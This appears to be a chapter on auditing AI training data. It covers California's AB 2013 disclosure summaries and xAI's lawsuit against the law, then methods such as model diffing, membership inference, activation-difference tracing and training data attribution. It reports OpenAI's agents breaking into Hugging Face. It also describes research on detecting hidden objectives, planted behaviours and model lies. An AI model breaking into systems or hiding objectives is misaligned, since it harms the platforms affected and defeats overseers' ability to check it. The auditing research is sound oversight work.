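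The statement about GPT-6 Astra in the second row appears under "Model dependencies" in a summary that also lists synthetic data from three earlier GPT models. The distillation experiments show that a teacher model can pass on traits through its answers alone, so the statement does not rule out influence from those models.

OpenAI also writes that the summary's disclosures about types and quantities of data apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". So a later version could have the same summary even if OpenAI had changed the reward signal, as it did before the April 2025 update that flattered users. An auditor should ask what has changed since the summary's date, 2 September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra.

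The dates of OpenAI's summaries suggest that enforcement matters. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Both are first versions, and both appeared shortly before the Commission's powers took effect.

The "Sources and Owners of Datasets" section of Inflection AI's statement lists only broad categories (public, licensed and proprietary data) and names no outside source or owner. Such general wording may become the norm. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observes that many developers seem to have waited for OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their summaries and will probably base their own on them. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), those two summaries stop well short of details about particular datasets.

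In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues from the layout of Anthropic's California summary that Claude wrote it, and takes this as a sign that the company doesn't take the law seriously. The style is weak evidence of how seriously the company takes the law, since a model could write an accurate summary from good records. An auditor learns more by checking whether the summary contains any fact that wouldn't also be true of a competitor.

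### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 while the case continued. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or how general a "high-level" summary may be.

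xAI also says the disclosures would be of little use to consumers, who mainly want to know how a model performs. It points out that it already publishes test results, including one for political bias. Rivals, on the other hand, could use information about its sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods to copy its models.

According to the motion itself, the differences between companies' models depend largely on their data, so a buyer who knew the data could anticipate some of those differences. Testing the models, which xAI could suggest instead, reveals only the faults that someone thinks to test for. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, gives the example of a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, which will badly misjudge weekend traffic. A buyer who knew about the training data would know to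 test the model on a Saturday. A buyer who knew that all of a chatbot's raters lived in one country could likewise test its advice on customs in other countries.

The brief is less convincing when it presents bias as a technical matter, separate from the editorial judgements that the constitution protects. The missing weekends are a technical gap, but choosing whose ratings to use in training a model to handle a family quarrel is partly a moral decision. xAI is right that a government shouldn't make that decision for a company, but AB 2013 leaves the choice of data to the developer and requires only a description of it.

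Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Popular AI reports that the court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The law stays in force during the appeal. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling won't settle whether the law is constitutional.

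The result may depend on which free-speech test the judges apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test, because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech. California told the appeals court that information to help consumers choose between models is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology proposes an even more lenient test, which courts use for factual and uncontroversial product information such as ingredient labels. If the court applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI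 transparency laws*.

Even if California wins, auditors might not benefit much. The state's lawyers argue that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. This defence is strongest if the summaries can be very general, but very general summaries give auditors little they can use. The law sets no clear minimum or upper limit on what developers must disclose, and at the hearing Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

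### Reasons for secrecy

The trade-secret argument has some force. In its motion, xAI gives the example of legal data. Many developers might train on text from the courts' own websites, while one might also use a less obvious public source, which a competitor could copy the same day it learned of it. In its reply on appeal, xAI adds that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

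This is a reason not to publish everything, but an auditor can examine data that isn't public. xAI says it gives employees access only to the datasets they need and only for as long as a project requires. A developer could give an auditor the same kind of access under a confidentiality agreement. Governments can also collect information without publishing all of it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology describes a law under which drug companies report to an agency, which publishes what it receives except trade secrets.

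Lawsuits give developers another reason to say little, since a list of sources can become evidence of copyright infringement. OpenAI's copyright counsel urged California lawmakers not to require developers to tell rights holders whether their works are in a training set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). He pointed to cooperation with rights holders, such as OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press. The public learns little from such contracts about the text of people who don't have one. But many facts that matter for a model's values, such as the instructions to raters or the share of Hungarian text, would hardly help a newspaper prove that a developer had copied its articles.

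Some critics of disclosure laws say developers can't supply the information. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) makes this argument about a separate bill that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. The information often doesn't exist, because nobody keeps a reliable record of who owns each of billions of web pages. This is a good objection to requiring a complete list of works, but it doesn't apply to a filter's rules, a judge's rubric or the name of a teacher model, because the developer wrote or chose those.

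Developers have privacy and security reasons to withhold the texts themselves and some of their filtering rules. User conversations and office messages contain personal details, and someone who knew a filter's exact rules could write harmful text that gets past it. Publishing totals and proportions carries much less risk. An auditor can examine the withheld material on the developer's own computers and take away only notes that the developer has checked for personal details.

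Public disclosure still has an advantage over private access, because an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can't tell users everything. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that companies control access to information about their systems and that transparency laws help people make decisions as citizens as well as consumers. Developers could sensibly publish facts that reveal little to a competitor, such as the share of each language in the data and the countries where raters live, and disclose exact sources and filter rules only to auditors.

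### The choices behind a list

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that longer lists of datasets would solve the problem. A description of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why the developer included it or how anyone could object. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example, run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these find pages or which they collect first. Orr cites research showing that such decisions can favour older, well-linked sites of English-language institutions. Two developers could both truthfully disclose "public web pages" even if the pages they collected gave quite different accounts of a village dispute.

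Orr also objects to how developers document their work. Developers make many decisions as problems come up, and these decisions affect later stages of development. But the finished document presents a tidy sequence of steps, so readers can't see where the developers could have chosen differently.

Lists of sources are still useful, because an auditor who knows that a model trained on a certain newspaper can compare the model's advice with that newspaper's articles. Explanations of how a developer chose its data can add to this. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, chose its mixture of topics by predicting results on mathematics, code and question answering. An auditor who knows this can see that advice about family quarrels played no part in the choice, which the final percentages alone wouldn't show. Explanations have a weakness that lists don't, since a developer can think of a good reason after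 the fact, but a dated record of the options it considered is harder to invent.

### What to request

The request should name one exact model version and ask the developer to explain each refusal, because "we never recorded it" and "our licence forbids it" call for different follow-up questions. The last column gives a fallback that reveals less to competitors.

| Subject | What to request | If the developer refuses |
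|---|---|---|
| Changes | Everything that differs from the previous release in data, filters and rewards | Written confirmation of which older documents still apply |
| Sources and proportions | For each training stage, the name, tokens and number of readings of every source above 0.1 percent | Whether each type of source is below 0.1 percent, between 0.1 and 1 percent, or above 1 percent |
| Languages | Tokens per language, with translated and synthetic text counted separately | The same figures for the languages that your users write in |
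| Filters | The rules, the share of each source they removed, and a random sample of 200 removed texts | The filter's decisions on 200 texts that you supply, including some about family and religious customs |
| Raters | Full instructions and rubrics, with the number of raters, their countries and the ratings each one gave | A chance to read the instructions on the developer's premises |
| Teacher models | The exact version of every model that wrote, rewrote, selected or scored text, with any hidden instructions | Whether a teacher came from another company, and how each one did on your value tests |
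| User conversations | The products and countries they came from, the consent default, and the weight of user ratings in the reward | Whether user ratings affected the reward at all |
| Decisions | Dated records of the mixtures, filters and rubrics that the developer tried and rejected, with the results | The full record of one decision that you choose |

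## Auditing a model whose training data is closed

Suppose a housing charity uses a commercial assistant to answer tenants' questions. Before an update, the assistant corrected a tenant who insisted that her landlord could change the locks after one missed payment, but now it apologises and agrees with her. The charity's auditor writes 300 conversations in which a user wrongly objects to a correct answer. The old version abandons the correct answer in 36 conversations (12 percent) and the new version in 93 (31 percent). The 19-point increase has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the model really has become more deferential.

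The developer's published data summary doesn't explain why the assistant became more agreeable. The cause could be ratings from users who like agreement, example answers generated by a deferential teacher model, or a new instruction in the system prompt to be accommodating. The auditor's access determines how many of these causes she can rule out. She may have access only to the model's answers, or also to its parameters, its training data, or everything needed to repeat the training.

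### Answers only

Anyone who still has access to both versions of a model can send them the same prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a way to compare the answers without deciding in advance which differences to look for. Two models answer 1,000 prompts from WildChat, and a third model describes how each pair of answers differs. A program groups similar descriptions, and a model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new version apologises more often".

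The auditor should also compare the old version with itself, because two random samples from the same model will differ too. The method can easily miss a rare change. If one prompt in 500 contains a mistaken objection, 1,000 prompts will include about two, which is too few to form a group, so the auditor wrote 300 prompts of her own.

She can partly test from outside whether the system prompt caused the change. Many developers sell direct access to a model through a programming interface, where the customer writes the system prompt. If the rate there falls to about 12 percent, the product's own instructions are the likely cause. If it stays at 31 percent, training is more likely, but the developer may add hidden instructions to the interface too. She could also give the old version a line telling it to be accommodating. If its rate jumped to 31 percent, that would show that such a line could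 cause the change, but not that it did.

The interface and the product may also run different copies of the model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Perplexity, a search company that had fine-tuned a DeepSeek model to remove political censorship. A copy compressed to 8 bits per parameter refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the uncompressed copy did not refuse. Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed copy but was serving the compressed one, a fault it had fixed by April 2025. An update such as compression can therefore change a model's behaviour without new training data.

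Rager and colleagues used an automated search for topics that a model refuses to discuss. Their program writes the start of the model's answer, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and lets the model continue. It takes up to ten topics from each list and removes duplicates. The model then writes six requests about each topic and tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half, the program counts the topic as forbidden and uses it to start another round. The refusal test is necessary because a model that has to continue a list will produce one even if the topics on it are not forbidden.

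One test of the search used Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose public safety data covers 36 topics. Within 1,000 prompts, the search found 30 of them according to the paper's table, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model directly found 28. The search was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where asking directly failed to reveal the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

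The method works only if outsiders can write the start of the model's answer, which OpenAI, Google and xAI did not allow at the time. It also can't show whether a developer trained a refusal deliberately or the model generalised it from something else. Rager and colleagues say that finding out requires access to the training data. The search doesn't find blind spots either, because if training never led an assistant to suggest asking an older relative to speak to the uncle, it won't list that advice as forbidden.

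### Testing whether a text was in the training data

If the auditor suspects a particular source, such as a public set of ratings, she can try a membership test, which estimates whether a model trained on a given text. Most of these tests assume that a model predicts text it has seen better than text it hasn't. One of the oldest calculates

$$z(x)=\frac{-\log p(x)}{C(x)}$$

where *p(x)* is the probability the model gives to text *x*, and *C(x)* is the text's size after ordinary file compression. Dividing by *C(x)* keeps repetitive text from looking familiar just because it is easy to predict. A low score suggests that the model has seen the text. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities for this, and a developer may not provide them.

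Researchers grade membership inference tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text as more familiar than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that the tests barely beat guessing in most settings. One reason they gave is that a model reads most of a huge corpus only once or a few times, so a single text leaves little trace. The other is that an article missing from the corpus may share long passages with pages that are in it, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

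Some earlier tests had looked much better because of a flaw in their design. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as outside texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a simple word-counting program could tell the two groups apart by their age, without consulting the model. It identified 94.7 percent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the outside texts.

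To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used models whose developers had published the shuffled order of the training text. They took a copy saved partway through training and compared text it had already been trained on with text that came later in the same order. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, six tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than guessing.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to later stages of training, using Olmo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. It matched the two groups of texts by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. The best of 18 tests had an average AUC of 0.68, but results varied widely with the type of data. The table gives average AUCs for the tests that scored at least 0.60 overall.

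| Training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| School mathematics problems with worked reasoning | 0.90 |
| Web pages | 0.62 |
| Example answers from real chatbot conversations | 0.62 |
| Scientific papers | 0.50 |
| Preference pairs | 0.50 |

For preference pairs, where the auditor would look for flattering ratings, these tests did no better than a coin toss.

Testing many texts at once can help. If scores for training texts and outside texts follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.62 means that a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of outside texts catches about 11 percent of training texts. That is useless for a single article, but in an archive of 1,000 articles, the auditor would expect about 110 flags if the model had trained on it and 50 if it hadn't. To set the threshold, the auditor needs outside articles that closely resemble the archive. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching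 the two groups, AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

Tests of whether a text was in a model's training data work better on models fine-tuned on a small dataset. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, examined the tokens a model predicts wrongly, because even there the model gives unusually high probabilities to text from its training data. On a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, their test identified 46.7 percent of training texts at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for earlier work. Stronger tests of large models typically require training many comparison models (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*), which few outsiders can afford.

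Even a reliable positive result would show only that a text was in the model's training data, not that the text had changed the model's values.

### With the parameters

An auditor who can run the model herself can test the housing assistant without its system prompt. If the new version still gives way in 31 percent of conversations, the prompt isn't the cause, but if the rate drops to 12 percent, it is. She should confirm that her copy matches the one users get, including its compression.

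The parameters also let her compare what happens inside the two versions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 models that had each been through fine-tuning on one narrow subject. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through each model and its original, and recorded the activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For token position *j*, the average difference is

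$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left[h_j^{\text{new}}(x)-h_j^{\text{old}}(x)\right]$$

where *h_j(x)* is the list of activations at that position in text *x*, and *n* is the number of texts. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the differences still pointed to its subject. When the team translated them into words, a model trained on number lists from a cat-loving teacher produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the difference to a model's activations while it wrote made its answers resemble the fine-tuning text.

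The team then had GPT-5 guess what each model had learned. Given these clues and allowed to ask each model five questions, GPT-5 identified the broad subject or aim for 91 percent of the models. With 50 questions and no clues, it did so for 39 percent. The clues also worked when the team compared the fine-tuned model with a base model, even though the two also differed by ordinary chat training.

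The 91 percent figure overstates success at auditing values, because a model trained on bad medical advice counted as a success if GPT-5 named either medicine or bad advice, and only the second concerns values. Descriptions detailed enough to score at least 4 out of 5 were much rarer, at 30 percent with the clues and 1 percent without them.

Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning set also hides the trace. The team fine-tuned models on 40,000 documents about false facts, mixed with general web text. Adding one web document for every ten documents about false facts weakened the trace considerably, and when there were equal numbers of each, GPT-5's average grade was never above 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

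This probably happens because every document in a narrow set shares a subject, so a model can improve its predictions by favoring that subject on every input. When the team reset this constant difference to its original value, the models predicted the fine-tuning text less well, but two of the three predicted ordinary text better. Favoring one subject helps less when the training set is mixed. Since commercial post-training mixes many tasks, the auditor shouldn't take a missing trace as evidence that the ratings or the synthetic answers are harmless.

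Other methods may find different traces. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) discusses a technique that compares parameters rather than activations and finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer most. In test models with hidden behaviours, a monitor built on these directions stopped up to 100 percent of the requests that triggered the behaviour, with under 1 percent false alarms. The technique doesn't describe the directions in words, and nobody had compared it with the activation method on the same models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores whether a model that describes activations in words can also describe the difference between two models.

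The auditor may also want to compare the assistant with a suspected teacher model that comes from another company and has a different internal structure. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) offers a method for such pairs, but recommends it as a first step towards finding unexpected differences, with other methods to confirm them.

She would probably learn more from copies of the assistant saved after each stage of post-training. If the rate jumps from 12 to 28 percent after supervised fine-tuning, before the developer has used any ratings, the ratings can't have caused that jump. If it jumps during preference optimisation, the ratings are the most likely cause, but the teacher's synthetic answers may have given the model a slight tendency to defer, which preference optimisation then strengthened.

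### Internals, more questions or more computing power

Developers are reluctant to give outsiders access to a model's internals, so it helps to know when an auditor can do without that access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the target model each network could access, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had.

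One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. With a reasonably large auditing network, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between outputs. Measuring how often an assistant gives way is a similar task, so the housing charity would benefit more from another 300 conversations than from access to the assistant's parameters.

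The results were different when the network had to detect a developer who passed off a classifier's response to one input as its response to another. With only the final prediction, the network did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised its AUC by 0.08, and two of the three hidden layers added another 0.06 and 0.05. An auditor who suspects a developer of substituting responses therefore needs access to the model's internals.

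In detecting lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, access to the models' internals could partly substitute for more data, and vice versa. The average AUC was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to internals, 0.92 with 100 conversations and access to the hidden layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and access to that layer. Access to layers further from the output added almost nothing, and a larger auditing network helped only slightly.

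The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these lies, and training on more conversations often lowered it further. An auditor who trains a detector on flattery about users' poems shouldn't trust it to find deference to users about tenancy law.

Goyal and colleagues warn that three tasks can't represent all audits. The first two used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and none of the tasks involved finding the cause of a trait or gave the auditor the target model's training data. They cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's parameters and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. That result supports giving auditors deeper access, though it doesn't show whether the parameters or the data made the difference.

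### With the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can trace an answer back to documents that may have produced it. The simplest way is to search the data for the answer's exact words. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in an Olmo model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data. Such searches need an index such as infini-gram, which Shi and colleagues used to check whether any sequence of 13 tokens from a text occurred in Olmo 2's corpus.

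A match is good evidence of where a quotation or an odd phrase came from, but weaker evidence of where a value came from. The words "you're right, I apologise" may appear in thousands of training conversations, and in many of them the user was right. A model can also learn to give in to users from training answers that share no wording with its own.

Training data attribution estimates how a model's answer would change if a given document had been missing from the training data. Of the three approaches that Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) describe in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, the most accurate is to retrain the model on many different selections of its data. But one method of this kind required training over 100,000 small networks, which isn't feasible with large models. Finding training documents that produce activations similar to the answer's takes much less computation, but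 those documents aren't necessarily the ones that influenced the answer.

The third approach estimates the effect with calculus. Let *f* be the log-probability that the assistant gives way in a certain conversation. The estimated change in *f* from removing document *i* is

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{1}{n}\,g_f^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *g_f* and *g_i* measure how *f* and the model's error on document *i* change with each parameter. The matrix *H* describes how the total error curves around the trained parameters, and so how far the parameters would move if document *i* were removed. A large negative result means removing the document would make the assistant less deferential.

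Calculating *g_i* for every document takes about as much compute as pretraining the model again. A developer can store a compressed version of each *g_i* as 16,384 numbers, which takes about a petabyte for 60 billion documents at one byte per number. In mid-2024, Cheng and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how accurate such shortcuts were on the largest models, but that they were already plausible for fine-tuned models, which have far fewer training examples. The formula also assumes a single training process that has fully converged, so it can't be used to tell whether a document mattered more early or late, or to follow an influence from pretraining through several later stages.

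An auditor can also have the developer run her queries on its own computers and take away only the totals. For the housing assistant, she would ask for:

- the preference pairs in which a user wrongly objects and only one answer gives way, and how often that answer won
- the share of the synthetic example answers that give way to a wrong objection, and the teacher's own rate on her 300 conversations
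- the dates of every change to the system prompt, the reward and the raters' instructions

The last request depends on the developer having kept records. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a dated, tamper-evident log. It would link each model version to its prompts, preference data and reward models, and to the people who approved them. If the assistant's behaviour changed one week and the only entry for that week was a new system prompt, the auditor would know to examine that prompt first, though the log would miss any change that nobody entered.

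An auditor's terms of access matter as much as the amount of access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions that both sides had agreed on beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An auditor of training data should insist on follow-up queries, because auditors usually have new questions after seeing the first totals.

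Suppose the deferential answer won 58 percent of the relevant preference pairs, and the teacher defers in 27 percent of the 300 conversations. Both sources then appear to have contributed to the model's deference, but the auditor can't determine from these counts how much each contributed. If only one had favoured deference, she would have strong reason to suspect it, though not proof, since a teacher can pass on traits that don't show in its text.

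### With everything

To measure how much one data source contributed to a model's values or blind spots, someone has to repeat the training with that source changed. An outsider who can't do this has to trust that the developer used the data it describes. Publishing the data and code doesn't fully solve the problem, because different chips add numbers in different orders, which changes how the totals are rounded. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Two training runs with the same data and code therefore produce slightly different models, and a checker can't tell a rounding difference from a secret change to the data.

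*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by fixing the order of every calculation and every piece of text. The team published the pretraining data, the code and a copy of the model from every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches the published one bit for bit. The team estimates that training this way was about five times slower than with standard software.

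One person can't replay the whole run, which took 48 powerful chips nearly 28 days, so the team wants many volunteers to check different steps. If a developer had slipped undisclosed text into *k* of the *N* steps, and volunteers checked *m* steps at random, the chance that they would miss all the altered ones is roughly

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

Open-1B had 80,957 training steps. If ten were altered and volunteers checked a tenth of the total, they would miss all ten about 35 percent of the time. If only one were altered, they would miss it 90 percent of the time. A few documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour, so a partial check could easily miss the steps that planted it.

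A full audit would show exactly which documents the model was trained on, but the auditor would still have to find out what the model learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a full audit makes it possible to be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

Open-1B is also a poor substitute for a commercial assistant. It has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific text. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, it scored 25.9 percent, about the same as guessing. It has had no post-training, so no ratings, example answers or user conversations could have made it deferential. Some effects that appear in larger models can also be absent from small ones, as Minder and colleagues found with their comments on moral principles. Open-1B can show that exact checking works across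 a whole pretraining run. Researchers could also use it to study how a known change in the text affects a small base model, but not to find out why the housing assistant now agrees with tenants.

For that, the developer has to repeat the assistant's own post-training, starting from the same base model. Four versions are enough to cover every combination of old and new ratings with old and new example answers. The auditor runs her 300 conversations on each, without a system prompt. The rates might look like this:

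| | Old example answers | New synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old ratings | 12% | 15% |
| New ratings | 24% | 31% |

In these invented results, the new ratings alone add 12 percentage points and the synthetic answers alone add 3. Together they add 19, so 4 points come from combining them. Going back to the old ratings would lower the rate from 31 to 15 percent, while replacing only the synthetic answers would lower it to 24 percent. The developer should train each version several times, since chance affects any single run.
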